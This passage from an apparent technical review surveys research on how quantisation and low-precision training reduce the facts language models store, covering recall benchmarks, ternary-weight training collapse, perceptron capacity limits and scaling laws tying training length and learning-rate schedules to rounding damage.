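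Wang and colleagues' second test used questions that combine two facts, such as the birthplace of a novel's author, where the model has to recall the author and then the author's birthplace. Quantisation reduced recall of the first fact by as much as 30 per cent, but recall of the second by only 4 per cent on average. Accuracy on the combined questions hardly changed, with an average loss of 0.77 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and in some cases it improved. They conclude that the damage is too small to make quantisation impractical.

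One study found that bitsandbytes preserved recall best, but the ranking of methods differs between studies. In *ACE-Compression* (2026), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58.1 per cent before quantisation on RoleEval, a test of knowledge about people and fictional characters. After 4-bit quantisation, it scored 56.6 per cent with AWQ, 55.8 with GPTQ and 51.7 with bitsandbytes.

Compression can also make a model lose many correct answers while its overall accuracy changes much less, because some of its wrong answers become right. In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) looked separately at the PopQA questions that a model had answered correctly before compression. After three mild forms of compression, including 4-bit GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B got between 22 and 35 per cent of these questions wrong, even though standard measures suggested little damage.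 The compressed model often remained confident in its new wrong answers, with a typical confidence of 0.4 to 0.6.

Wu and colleagues found that, after quantisation, models kept a slightly larger share of their correct answers about obscure subjects than about popular ones. At 4 bits, each group's retention was within about 5 percentage points of the average. The difference may arise because models can guess some answers about obscure people, such as a common occupation, without having stored the fact. Accuracy was still much higher for popular subjects.

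### Small models that write words they cannot define

Compressing small models more heavily does much more harm. In *Saying, Not Knowing*, Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) tested 27 models with 350 million to 14 billion parameters in GGUF, a file format widely used to run models on personal computers. GGUF files often store the most sensitive parts of a model with more bits than the rest. The researchers tested each model at several compression levels, in most cases down to Q2_K, which averages about 2.6 bits per weight.

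The tests used 429 rare English words. In one task, the model had to write three sentences that included a given word. In the other, it had to define the word in one sentence. A program compared each definition with a list of about seven acceptable synonyms or phrases. Two language models also graded all 98,409 definitions, and their grades showed losses of similar size.

| Model | Definitions correct, 16-bit | Definitions correct, Q2_K | Word included, 16-bit | Word included, Q2_K |
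|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-4.0-H-1B | 84% | 48% | 91% | 89% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 82% | 32% | 89% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87% | 29% | 78% | 53% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89% | 77% | 96% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | 87% | 95% | 91% |

At Q2_K, every model with fewer than 2 billion parameters lost between 20 and 67 per cent of its correct definitions. Most models with 3 billion or more lost less than 15 per cent, although Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion, lost 43 per cent. Three others, with 3.1 to 3.8 billion parameters, stopped working almost entirely.

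The 16-bit version of Granite-4.0-H-1B correctly defined "dirge" as a mournful song. The Q2_K version suggested that the word might be a misspelling of "dire", but it could still write a sentence about taking "a dirge through Europe". The model can put the word in a sentence by copying it from the prompt, but defining it requires information stored in the weights.

The smallest models began losing definitions at higher precision than the larger ones did. At Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit setting, no model with a billion parameters or more lost a significant number of definitions, but the 350-million-parameter Granite model lost 12.5 per cent and the 500-million-parameter Qwen model lost 7.6 per cent.

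Singh and colleagues repeated the definition test with 100 common words. All eight models below 2 billion parameters lost more of the rare words than of the common ones, and the difference was statistically significant in six. This does not necessarily contradict the PopQA results, which come from models with 8 or 9 billion parameters and concern a subject's popularity on Wikipedia rather than a word's rarity.

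### Why can 4-bit models look almost unharmed?

Model size explains part of the difference between the released and synthetic models. The smallest Granite model is about 13 times as large as the 25M model, and Llama3-8B is about 300 times as large. Released models may also have more capacity left over after storing the facts they know, but nobody has measured how many bits they store.

The measured loss also depends on the form of the questions. In *UniComp* (2026), two models kept more than 97 per cent of their scores on knowledge benchmarks, most of them multiple choice, under three quantisation methods. A model answering a question with four options only has to rank the right answer above three others, compared with 299 in the synthetic test on universities. If rounding gave each wrong answer an independent 1 per cent chance of overtaking the right one, the model would be right 97 per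 cent of the time with four options, but only 5 per cent of the time with 300. Real errors are not independent, but the effect may help explain why Allen-Zhu and Li saw larger losses for facts with more possible values.

The capacity formula is also stricter than a quiz because it penalises confident mistakes. Suppose a quantised model gives the correct university a probability close to 1 for half the people and a probability of one in 100,000 for the rest. It answers half the questions correctly, but its average loss is about 8.3 bits, slightly worse than the 8.2 bits of a model that guesses evenly, so its measured knowledge of universities is zero. Some of the capacity loss in the synthetic tests may therefore come from badly judged probabilities, which would matter less to someone who only reads the answers.

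Average loss on ordinary text can understate how much knowledge quantisation removes, because most tokens carry no rare facts. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared average loss with accuracy on factual questions. They mainly rounded activations, the numbers a model computes while it runs, but their conclusions did not change when they also rounded the weights to 4 bits.

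At the best settings, quantisation raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 6 to 16 per cent. This corresponds to a rise in loss of only 0.08 to 0.21 bits per token, yet the models gave 10 to 23 per cent fewer correct answers to questions they had to answer from memory. Facts that none of the three other models in the study had learned were six to eight times as likely to disappear as facts that all three had learned.

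Perplexity is an equally poor predictor of the loss of rare words. In Singh and colleagues' tests at Q2_K, it rose by similar amounts in two models (47.6 and 44.7 per cent), but the first lost 43.6 per cent of its correct definitions and the second lost only 3.6 per cent.

### Facts erased and facts harder to reach

A wrong answer doesn't prove that rounding has erased the fact, because the rounded weights may still contain enough information to identify the right answer even though the model no longer ranks it first. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) investigated this in four released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, quantised with GPTQ. The test questions covered 39 kinds of facts, such as birthplaces and capital cities.

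At 4 bits, the right answer usually remained among the five most probable words, even when the model got the question wrong. The researchers tried to recover the lost facts without further training. They first kept the most sensitive weights (the first two layers in Llama and Mistral) at higher precision, which raised the average to between 4.1 and 4.25 bits per weight. They then found the layer at which the model was most confident and gave that layer's prediction more influence on the final answer.

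| Model | Known facts lost at 4 bits | Lost facts recovered with more precise weights | Recovered with both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27% | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12% | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12% | 34% | 64% |

The first step, restoring precision, puts back information that rounding had removed, so it shows that the damage is concentrated in a few weights, not that the 4-bit model still contained the facts. The second step adds no information and only makes better use of what the network already computes. In Qwen3-8B it doubled the share of facts recovered, so many of those facts must still have been present. But the reported recovery rates cover only facts that the 4-bit models could no longer recall, so they don't show whether the second step would make correct answers wrong.

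Wang and colleagues instead infer that quantisation damages information stored in the last two layers, because the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that contributed most to the right answers weakened mainly there. A weaker signal from earlier layers could produce the same pattern. In Llama-3.1-8B, Zhou and colleagues found that rounding only the first few layers to 4 bits and leaving the rest at 16 bits sharply reduced accuracy.

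At 2 bits, neither step could repair the models. The right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the models mostly produced common words such as "the". The 2-bit layers could not process even correct intermediate results taken from the 16-bit model. In Llama-3.1-8B, rounding just the first two layers to 2 bits reduced accuracy from 100 to 42 per cent on facts that had survived 4-bit rounding. However, the larger GGUF models kept most of their definitions at an average of 2.6 bits per weight, so not every model close to 2 bits fails this way.

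Nobody has tried to recover lost facts from the quantised biography models. One way would be to adapt the question-answering test Allen-Zhu and Li used on their 16-bit models, by training a small add-on on questions about half of the people while keeping the 4-bit weights fixed, then testing it on the other half. Any correct answers beyond chance must come from facts still stored in the 4-bit weights.

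## Does training at low precision preserve more knowledge?

At 4 bits, a model trained with rounded weights keeps far more knowledge than one rounded after training. Paudel and Sheshappanavar's 25M-parameter model stored 1.0 bits per parameter when they trained it with 4-bit weights, but at most 0.17 when they trained it at 16 bits and then rounded it to 4 bits. Training with rounded weights brought no benefit at 8 bits. With ternary weights, it was the only method that preserved any measurable knowledge, but the amount rose during the first half of training and then collapsed.

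### Training with rounded weights

Quantisation-aware training keeps a full-precision copy of every weight. At each step, the software rounds these copies, runs a batch of text through the network with the rounded weights and measures the loss. It then calculates how each weight should change and applies that change to the full-precision copy. When training ends, developers keep the rounded weights and discard the full-precision copies.

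The higher-precision copies of the weights are necessary because a single update is much smaller than the gap between the available values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and a weight's copy is 0.23, so the network uses 0.2. If each update adds 0.001, the copy reaches 0.251 after 21 updates and the network switches to 0.3. Without the copy, the weight would round back to 0.2 after every update.

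Rounding also makes the updates hard to calculate. A tiny change in a weight's unrounded copy usually leaves the rounded weight the same, so the loss doesn't change and the update would be zero. The usual solution, the straight-through estimator, treats the rounded weight as if it changed by the same amount as its copy.

Training with low-precision weights predates today's language models. In *Quantized Neural Networks*, Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues (2016) trained an image-recognition network with 1-bit weights that reached 51 per cent accuracy. BitNet, a design for language models with binary or ternary weights, keeps the gradients (the calculated directions of change) at high precision, as *Low-Resolution Neural Networks* (2025) describes. Training this way therefore takes no less computation, as Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Precision*. The savings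 come when someone runs the finished model.

Ternary rounding is much coarser than 4-bit rounding. Paudel and Sheshappanavar divide each group of 64 weights by the group's average size and round the results to −1, 0 or 1. For the four weights 0.70, 0.26, 0.26 and −0.04, the average size is 0.315, so the first three all become 0.315 and the last becomes 0, which erases the difference between 0.70 and 0.26. Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that getting good models even at 4 bits would require quantisation-aware training, but they did not test this.

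### How much could coarse weights store?

Physicists and mathematicians have worked out exact storage limits for the perceptron, a single-layer network that multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total is high enough. They assign random yes-or-no answers to M random inputs and ask whether any set of weights reproduces them all. Each answer is worth one bit, so the largest achievable M/N is the capacity in bits per weight.

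If every weight must be +1 or −1, there are 2^N possible settings. Any one setting answers a random question correctly half the time, so the expected number of settings that answer all M correctly is

2^N · 2^(−M) = 2^(N−M)

The average number of solutions falls below one when M exceeds N, so the capacity can't be more than 1 bit per weight. The real limit is lower, because a few sets of questions have very many solutions and inflate the average. In 1989, Krauth and Mézard calculated a limit of about 0.833 using a non-rigorous method from physics. Brice Huang proved in *Capacity threshold for the Ising perceptron* (2024) that the capacity cannot exceed this value, provided that a certain function has its maximum where plots suggest. Ding and Sun had already proved the matching lower bound under a similar condition. *The storage capacity of the Ising perceptron* (2026) completed the proof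 with a computer-assisted check of the remaining conditions.

The limit is 2 bits per weight at unlimited precision, so restricting weights to two values more than halves the capacity. If each weight can take L values, the counting argument gives a maximum of log₂ L bits per weight, or 1.58 for ternary weights. *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks* notes that above four values, the unlimited-precision limit of 2 bits is the tighter bound.

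Allowing each weight more possible values soon adds little capacity. *Learning may need only few bits of synaptic precision* (Baldassi, Gerace and colleagues, 2016) studies perceptrons whose weights are whole numbers from 0 to L. Their capacity is 0.59 with two values and approaches 1 as L grows, roughly as 1 − 0.5/L^0.85. By this formula, 3-bit weights reach 90 per cent of the capacity of continuous weights, 4-bit weights 95 per cent and 8-bit weights more than 99 per cent. The loss of capacity from coarse weights also depends on the type of network. *Storage capacity of networks with discrete synapses and sparsely encoded memories* (2021) reports that binary weights reduced capacity by a factor of only about 1.5 in a type of network that stores patterns by a fixed rule.

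These limits assume the best possible weights, which training may not find. Finding weights that fit the data is easy for a perceptron with continuous weights, but with binary weights it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Most binary solutions are also isolated from one another. Baldassi and colleagues showed that there are rare, dense clusters of solutions at loads up to at least 90 per cent of capacity, and that some practical algorithms can reach them. A network with coarse weights can therefore store much less than its limit because of how it is trained.

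### From 32 bits to 16

Transformers do not use most of their numerical precision to store data. Morris and colleagues repeated their random-string experiment with 32-bit training and found an average capacity of 3.83 bits per parameter, compared with 3.51 at 16 bits. Adding 16 bits of memory per parameter therefore increased capacity by 0.32 bits, or 9 per cent. The gain ranged from 1 to 20 per cent across 16 networks with 80,000 to 6.9 million parameters.

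The unused bits may still help during training, when they record updates too small to matter individually. Quantisation-aware training keeps them for that purpose and drops them afterwards. But the comparison does not show how far precision can fall before the model stores less. A model that holds 3.5 bits of random text per parameter would have only half a bit per parameter to spare at 4-bit precision, and it could not hold that much text at 3-bit precision.

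### Low precision as a smaller model

An early attempt to predict the cost of low-precision training treated coarse weights as equivalent to fewer weights. Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 220 million parameters on up to 26 billion tokens, with weights of 3 to 12 bits, and compared them with 16-bit models. They fitted the loss with

L = A / N_eff^α + B / D^β + E

where D is the number of training tokens and A, B, E, α and β are constants. N_eff is the effective parameter count. For a model with N weights of P bits each,

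N_eff = N · (1 − e^(n − P/γ))

with fitted values of 2.67 for γ and 0.30 for n. (The main text leaves out n, which appears in an appendix.) At 4 bits, the formula gives an effective count of about 70 per cent of N, so a 4-bit model with 100 million parameters should have about the same loss as a 16-bit model with 70 million.

Later work has kept this idea and refined it. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) uses a similar formula for models with very coarse weights. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026), a mathematical analysis of a simpler problem, supports the idea for integer rounding. But it finds that floating-point rounding, whose error is proportional to the size of the number being rounded, leaves the effective size unchanged. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) separates what rounded weights can represent from how well training finds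 good weights, and notes that part of the training error may remain even with more training.

Kumar and colleagues measured only the loss on ordinary text. Their formula would predict how much knowledge a model stores only if the number of stored facts fell in proportion to the effective parameter count, and testing that requires counting the facts.

### Retention in models of four sizes

Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained GPT-2-style models on synthetic biographies at five precisions. The models, labelled 2.5M, 10M, 25M and 50M, actually have 1.95, 9.3, 27.3 and 47.1 million parameters. The number of people rose with model size, from 75,000 to 1.96 million, so that every model had the same amount to learn per parameter. Training again used 1,000 exposures. The table gives retention, which is the capacity of each low-precision model divided by that of an otherwise identically trained 16-bit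 model.

| Precision | 2.5M | 10M | 25M | 50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| int8 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| int4 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| int3 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Ternary | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.06 |

The 50M column is the least certain because it has only one run each for int8, int4 and int3. That may be why int3 appears to do better than int4 there. The 2.5M figures are also hard to interpret, since even the 16-bit model at that size was far below its capacity.

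Ternary weights raised perplexity by much less than they reduced measured capacity. In the three smaller sizes, perplexity rose by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, while capacity fell by factors of 2.7, 4.3 and 11. At 50M, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.9 and capacity fell by a factor of 17.

A fixed storage limit per weight doesn't explain why larger models did worse. The models all had the same number of weights per person, so such a limit would have produced the same retention at every size. But the 50M ternary model held about 4.4 million bits, hardly more than the 4.2 million in the 25M model.

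Paudel and Sheshappanavar trained the 25M model on 371,000 people instead of 1.12 million to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of data. The 16-bit model stored less than before, as expected with less to learn, but the ternary model stored more than twice as much, at 0.36 bits per parameter instead of 0.16. The smaller dataset also meant fewer updates, so they extended the ternary run to 3,029 exposures to match the original number of updates, and it reached 0.39 bits per parameter. The ternary model evidently had room for more facts than it stored when trained on the larger dataset.

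### The rise and collapse

During training on the full dataset, the measured capacity of the 25M ternary models rose to about 0.34 bits per parameter after roughly 550 to 600 exposures, then fell abruptly. Training four times as long delayed the fall but did not prevent it.

The timing of the collapse depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. In the standard schedule, the rate rises to a peak of 0.0005 and then declines gradually to 0.00005. The 25M models collapsed when the rate had fallen to between 0.0001 and 0.00016, whether training lasted 1,000 exposures or 4,000. Two of the three 50M models collapsed earlier, at 0.00038. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar held the rate at its peak throughout, none of four 25M runs collapsed.

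A further experiment tested whether the decline in learning rate itself caused the collapse. Runs starting from two healthy models continued training at various fixed rates for up to 500 exposures. All eight runs at rates between 0.0001 and 0.0002 collapsed, after 170 to 410 exposures, but neither of the two runs at 0.0004 did. The risk therefore comes from training for a long time at certain learning rates. Going back to the peak rate for 250 exposures did not restore the collapsed models, which averaged only 0.13 to 0.16, while a new model reached 0.27 in the same time.

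The collapse also depends on the training method. All these runs used a version of the straight-through estimator that ignores updates to weights outside the available range. Models trained with two alternatives, one without this restriction and one that rounds up or down at random, did not collapse under the standard schedule. One of the three 16-bit models at 50M had a similar collapse, so the failure is not unique to low precision.

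### One attribute that the model never learns

Almost all of the measured loss comes from a single word, the month of birth. The table shows the average loss in bits on several items for one ternary 25M model before and after a collapse, along with the loss of a model that guesses evenly among the possible answers.

| | Guessing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 3.6 | 3.7 | 22.7 |
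| Birth day | 4.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Birth year | 7.6 | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Birth city | 7.6 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Name | 27.3 | 24.3 | 24.9 |

The model had never learned the months. Before the collapse it did slightly worse than guessing, and afterwards it was extremely confident in wrong answers. Everything else stayed about the same. All 11 collapsed models that Paudel and Sheshappanavar examined showed this pattern.

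The cause lies in the output head, the model's last layer, which has one row of weights for each word the model can produce. The size of a row limits how strongly the model can favour that word. In one collapsing run, the average size of the rows for the 12 months grew from 18.5 to 41.7, while the other rows shrank slightly, and the largest score for a month rose from 431 to 11,879. As long as the model can't predict the month, its errors keep updating those rows. Paudel and Sheshappanavar interpret the collapse as the result of this unchecked growth.

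Rounding can make the damage appear and disappear. At one point in the same run, the largest score fell from 6,937 to 27 and the loss on months returned to the level of guessing. The full-precision copies of the weights had barely changed, but the 4-bit output head had rounded to a different set of values.

To test whether an unlearned word was responsible, Paudel and Sheshappanavar changed the biographies and trained two new 25M ternary models for each change. They adjusted the number of people each time to keep the total information the same.

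| Change to the biographies | Final bits per parameter |
|---|---|
| None | 0.12 and 0.16 |
| No university or major | 0.13 and 0.14 |
| Birth date moved to the end | 0.11 and 0.14 |
| No birth month | 0.37 and 0.39 |
| Month determined by the first name | 0.38 and 0.39 |
| Month chosen from 200 words instead of 12 | 0.40 and 0.39 |
| Birth date replaced by an arbitrary 12-value tag | 0.13 and 0.13 |

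The collapse disappeared whenever the month was absent or the model could learn it, and an equally unlearnable tag brought the low scores back. The 200-word version is the strongest evidence, because it gives the model more to store yet improves the result. With more options, knowing the right one reduces the loss further, and the models did partly learn these months. Cutting only the output head's learning rate to a tenth also prevented the collapse in both runs trained from scratch. In models already partway through training, it sometimes only delayed the decline.

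### Do the models forget anything?

The evidence that collapsed models have lost facts is weak. A loss of 22.7 bits on the month is enough to cancel all the model's knowledge of a person's other attributes, and the scoring then counts that knowledge as zero. For the model in the table, measured capacity fell from 0.34 to 0.10 bits per parameter, and almost all of the remaining 0.10 came from names. Without the month, the calculation gives about 0.34 before the collapse and 0.33 after it.

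A second measure also shows no loss. Paudel and Sheshappanavar used the method of Morris and colleagues, which compares how well a model predicts biographies from its training data with how well it predicts biographies of new people. The method gave 0.56 bits per parameter for a healthy 25M ternary model and 0.57 for a collapsed one. They say they do not know how much of the measured collapse is lost knowledge.

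If most facts survive, the decline with model size is largely due to the scoring method. On the second measure, ternary models retained 20 per cent of 16-bit capacity at 10M parameters and 19 per cent at 25M. At 50M, the scoring software limits one term in the measure, which makes one of the two ternary results negative. Without that limit, the two runs score 0.64 and 0.71 bits per parameter, about a quarter of the 16-bit result.

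The collapse is still a fault, because a model that is certain of the wrong month will state it with confidence, and its probabilities for that question are useless. But a collapsed model would probably answer a question about Anya's university as well as before. The more serious shortfall existed before any collapse, when ternary models already held only about a fifth as much knowledge as 16-bit ones.

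### A shorter cooldown

Training usually ends with a learning-rate cooldown, in which the updates become smaller. Paudel and Sheshappanavar found that lowering the rate for ternary models raised capacity from about 0.34 to between 0.40 and 0.49 within ten exposures. If the rate stayed low, however, capacity eroded over the next few hundred exposures. They therefore kept the rate at its peak until the last 10 per cent of training, which cut the time spent at the most harmful rates from about 230 exposures to 23.

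The first two columns of figures give the capacity of the 25M models in bits per parameter. The last column gives the share of parameters that remain effective according to Kumar and colleagues' formula.

| Precision | Standard schedule | Short cooldown | Retention with short cooldown | Share predicted from loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.72 | 1.64 | | |
| int8 | 1.59 | 1.68 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
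| int4 | 1.00 | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| int3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Ternary | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

The gain from training at low precision increases as precision falls, from 6 per cent at int8 to 166 per cent for ternary weights. With the short cooldown, ternary models of 10M, 25M and 50M parameters had similar retention, between 0.24 and 0.26. A longer cooldown over the last third of training, which earlier work had found best for loss, reduced retention in the 25M ternary models to 0.15.

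Predictions of the month also account for much of this improvement, about two-thirds at int4 and three-quarters at int3, as calculated from the published losses. The int4 and int3 models did not collapse, but they too were badly wrong about the month under the standard schedule and close to guessing after a short cooldown. The rest of the gain suggests that the shorter cooldown helped the models store somewhat more.

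Once the schedule no longer distorts the results, they agree surprisingly well with Kumar and colleagues' earlier law. Paudel and Sheshappanavar point out the match for ternary weights, and it also holds at the other precisions. The agreement is partly luck, because the law's constants depend on the training set-up, as Kumar and colleagues caution, and they tested only 3 bits and above, which excludes ternary weights. But it supports their basic idea that a model with coarser weights behaves like one with fewer weights, both in how many facts it stores and in its average loss.

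It is unclear why ternary models stop at about 0.4 bits per parameter. Slow learning is an unlikely reason, because quadrupling the training time led to about the same peak. So did a higher learning rate, a different schedule for the weight penalty, and 16-bit precision in the embedding table and output head. The models may have reached a true storage limit, but the perceptron results suggest that such a limit should be higher. A perceptron with weights of +1 and −1 retains 42 per cent of the capacity it has with continuous weights, and ternary weights can do at least as well because they include both values. A perceptron is far simpler than a transformer, so this comparison is only suggestive. Training may also fail to find the best ternary weights, which is consistent with the perceptron theory.

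### Knowledge per bit of memory

For a device with limited memory, the relevant measure is the number of bits of fact stored per bit of weight. The ternary models use 4-bit weights in their embedding table and output head. In the 25M model, these two parts make up about an eighth of the parameters, which raises the average from 1.58 to 1.9 bits per weight. The results table uses the better of the two schedules for each precision and leaves out the scale factors.

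| Precision | Average bits per weight | Bits of fact per bit of weight |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 16 | 0.11 |
| int8 | 8 | 0.21 |
| int4 | 4 | 0.31 |
| int3 | 3.1 | 0.29 |
| Ternary | 1.9 | 0.22 |

Models trained at 4-bit precision store the most knowledge per bit of memory here. At these ratios, 7 GB could hold about 17 billion bits of fact in a 4-bit model and 12 billion in an 8-bit one. Among models rounded after training, 8-bit models stored more per bit of memory than 4-bit ones. Models trained with ternary weights do about as well as 8-bit ones if each weight is counted as 1.9 bits. Counting it as 1.58 bits would raise their ratio to 0.26 bits of fact per bit of memory.

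The advantage of 4 bits may depend on the training schedule. Under the standard schedule at 50M, the single int4 run held 0.13 bits of fact per bit of weight, while the single int8 run held 0.15. Paudel and Sheshappanavar tested only models with at most 47 million parameters, and only on synthetic data. They do not know whether ordinary text contains words that, like the birth month, appear often in the same position but are never learned.

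### Converting larger models to ternary weights

Most developers who want a ternary model would rather convert an existing model than train one from scratch. Rounding the weights alone does great damage. *RoleQ* (2026) reports that several recent conversion methods reduce Qwen3-8B's score on the MMLU questions from 77 per cent to between 26 and 35 per cent, when guessing would score 25 per cent. It also reports that training with ternary weights preserves much more of the model's performance but takes considerable computation.

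A short period of quantisation-aware training is not enough to preserve knowledge. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes converting Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 752 million parameters, to ternary weights using 72 million tokens of this training. To check whether the model still held facts it could no longer express, the researchers trained a simple classifier to read the answers to MMLU questions from the model's last layer. The classifier found the right answer 44 per cent of the time in the original model and 26 per cent in the ternary version. This suggests that the knowledge was gone, or at least no longer in a form that a simple classifier could read.

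The biography models show why the amount of training matters. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar converted a 16-bit model that held 1.68 bits per parameter, it lost about 90 per cent of its knowledge within 25 exposures. It then recovered to 0.37–0.40 bits per parameter, the same level as models trained with ternary weights from the start. The conversion preserved almost nothing, so the model had to relearn the facts from their repeated appearances in the data. Qwen3.5-0.8B was trained on only about one token for every ten parameters during its conversion, so few of the facts it had learned can have appeared again even once.

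## Does longer training make a model lose more when it is quantised?

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits or fewer usually does more damage the longer the model has trained. Two studies from 2024 attributed this to the number of training tokens and predicted that more data would eventually make a quantised model worse. Later experiments suggest that the learning rate is responsible instead. Most of the damage appears when developers lower the learning rate at the end of training, and with a suitable learning-rate schedule a small model can train on eight times as much text without becoming more vulnerable to rounding. All of this work measures loss or benchmark scores, so conclusions about stored facts are largely inferred.

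### The scaling law for rounding after training

The law that Kumar and colleagues fitted for low-precision training has a second part, which covers models trained at 16 bits and rounded afterwards. They rounded these models with GPTQ and measured the increase in loss, δ. It follows

δ = C · (D^0.507 / N^0.344) · e^(−P/0.591)

where D is the number of training tokens, N is the number of parameters outside the embedding table, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and C is a constant that depends on the set-up. The formula explained 97 per cent of the variation in δ. AWQ and rounding to nearest gave the same pattern with slightly different constants.

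Doubling the training tokens raises the damage from quantisation by 42 per cent, and doubling the model's size lowers it by 21 per cent. Removing one bit multiplies the damage by 5.4. The damage at 8 bits is therefore about 870 times smaller than at 4 bits, which fits the finding that int8 models keep almost all their knowledge.

Longer training can still be worthwhile despite the extra damage from rounding, because the loss before rounding keeps falling. In the same law, the part of the loss that more data can remove is 18,060 / D^0.4965. Suppose 4-bit rounding adds 0.05 nats to the loss of a model trained on 10 billion tokens. The formulas then give the following values for longer training.

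| Training tokens | Loss that more data could remove | Loss added by rounding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 0.196 | 0.050 | 0.246 |
| 20 billion | 0.139 | 0.071 | 0.210 |
| 40 billion | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.199 |
| 80 billion | 0.070 | 0.143 | 0.213 |

The sum is lowest at about 38 billion tokens. Beyond that point, the 16-bit model still improves but the 4-bit version gets worse. Because the two exponents on D are nearly equal, the turning point comes roughly where the two kinds of loss are the same size. Keeping one more bit per weight multiplies the number of tokens at the turning point by 5.4, while doubling the model's size multiplies it by only 1.27. Kumar and colleagues saw such a reversal in their smallest model, at several hundred tokens per parameter.

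Developers train many released models for longer than that. About 20 tokens per parameter give the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation, but developers often overtrain small models, using far more tokens, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama-3-8B was trained on about 2,000 tokens per parameter. If the law holds at that scale, rounding does the most harm to these small, overtrained models, which people most want to compress.

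### Are undertrained models easier to round?

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion from larger models in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*. They rounded 20 checkpoints (versions saved during training) of each of six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The latest checkpoints had been trained on 206 billion tokens. Across more than 1,500 rounded models, the damage grew by 44 per cent with each doubling of the tokens, almost the same rate as in the law of Kumar and colleagues. Large models and early checkpoints lost little, even at 3 bits. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that a model that loses little when rounded is probably undertrained, meaning that more data could still improve it considerably.

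They used their formula to predict how many tokens a model can train on before quantisation adds 0.2 nats to its loss. That increase lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 18 per cent.

| Parameters | Tokens at 3 bits | Tokens at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.11 trillion | 1.4 trillion |
| 7 billion | 0.30 trillion | 4.5 trillion |
| 70 billion | 1.0 trillion | 17 trillion |
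| 405 billion | 2.6 trillion | 48 trillion |

The last row extrapolates from the measurements to 34 times as many parameters and, at 4 bits, more than 200 times as many tokens. The formula predicts severe damage at 2 and 3 bits for models trained on 100 trillion tokens.

To explain this, Ouyang and colleagues compared the weights in successive checkpoints. Early in training the weights changed a lot, so a model that worked had to tolerate such changes. Later the weights often changed only in the third or fourth decimal place, so rounding could move them well outside their recent range.

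But a low learning rate also produces small changes, and Pythia's learning rate fell during training. Each later checkpoint had been trained on more tokens and had a lower learning rate, so these data cannot separate the two causes. Kumar and colleagues' design is better in this respect because each training length had its own run with a complete schedule. But they used a cosine schedule, in which the rate falls along a smooth curve for most of the run, so a longer run also spends more updates at low rates. A check with a linear decline gave the same result for the 30-million-parameter model, but it has the same weakness.

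### Similar damage after 12 billion tokens and after 100 billion

To separate the effect of training length from that of the learning rate, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (*Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, 2025) trained a 160-million-parameter model at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate only at the end. The main run lasted 100 billion tokens. They also started separate branches from it at 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, and lowered the learning rate in each branch.

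After the cooldown, 4-bit rounding raised the loss by a similar proportion in all six models. Kumar and colleagues' formula predicts that this increase would nearly triple between 12 billion and 100 billion training tokens. The increase grew slightly while the learning rate was constant and jumped during each cooldown. Two other quantisation methods gave the same pattern.

Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues then repeated the earlier comparison of training lengths using both kinds of learning-rate schedule. With cosine schedules, the damage from quantisation grew with the number of training tokens, as Kumar and colleagues had found. With a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown, the damage did not grow in a 160-million-parameter model, but it still grew slowly in a 70-million-parameter model.

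Released models provide evidence from much longer runs. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, was trained on 11 trillion tokens, with a constant learning rate for about the first 10 trillion. Damage from 4-bit rounding rose quickly at first and then stayed roughly level for trillions of tokens, although the formula of Ouyang and colleagues implies that damage more than triples with every tenfold increase in tokens. When the learning rate fell, the damage rose far above any earlier level. Accuracy on 12 benchmarks after 3-bit rounding showed a similar but noisier pattern.

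The four OLMo-2 models, with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, were first trained on 4 trillion to 6 trillion tokens with a cosine learning-rate schedule. The damage from quantisation grew gradually during this phase, then rose sharply in a short final phase when the learning rate was reduced steeply. The final phase also used different, higher-quality text, which could have contributed to the sharp rise. The 160-million-parameter experiment doesn't have this problem because its training text came from the same collection throughout.

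Some models did not fit this pattern. Apertus, with 8 billion parameters, had large and erratic rounding errors from the beginning, and the damage to Amber jumped partway through training for no known reason. In SmolLM3, after general training, training on longer texts reduced the damage, training on reasoning increased it, and instruction training reduced it again. Each stage added tokens, so token count alone cannot explain the reductions.

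### What is a sharp minimum?

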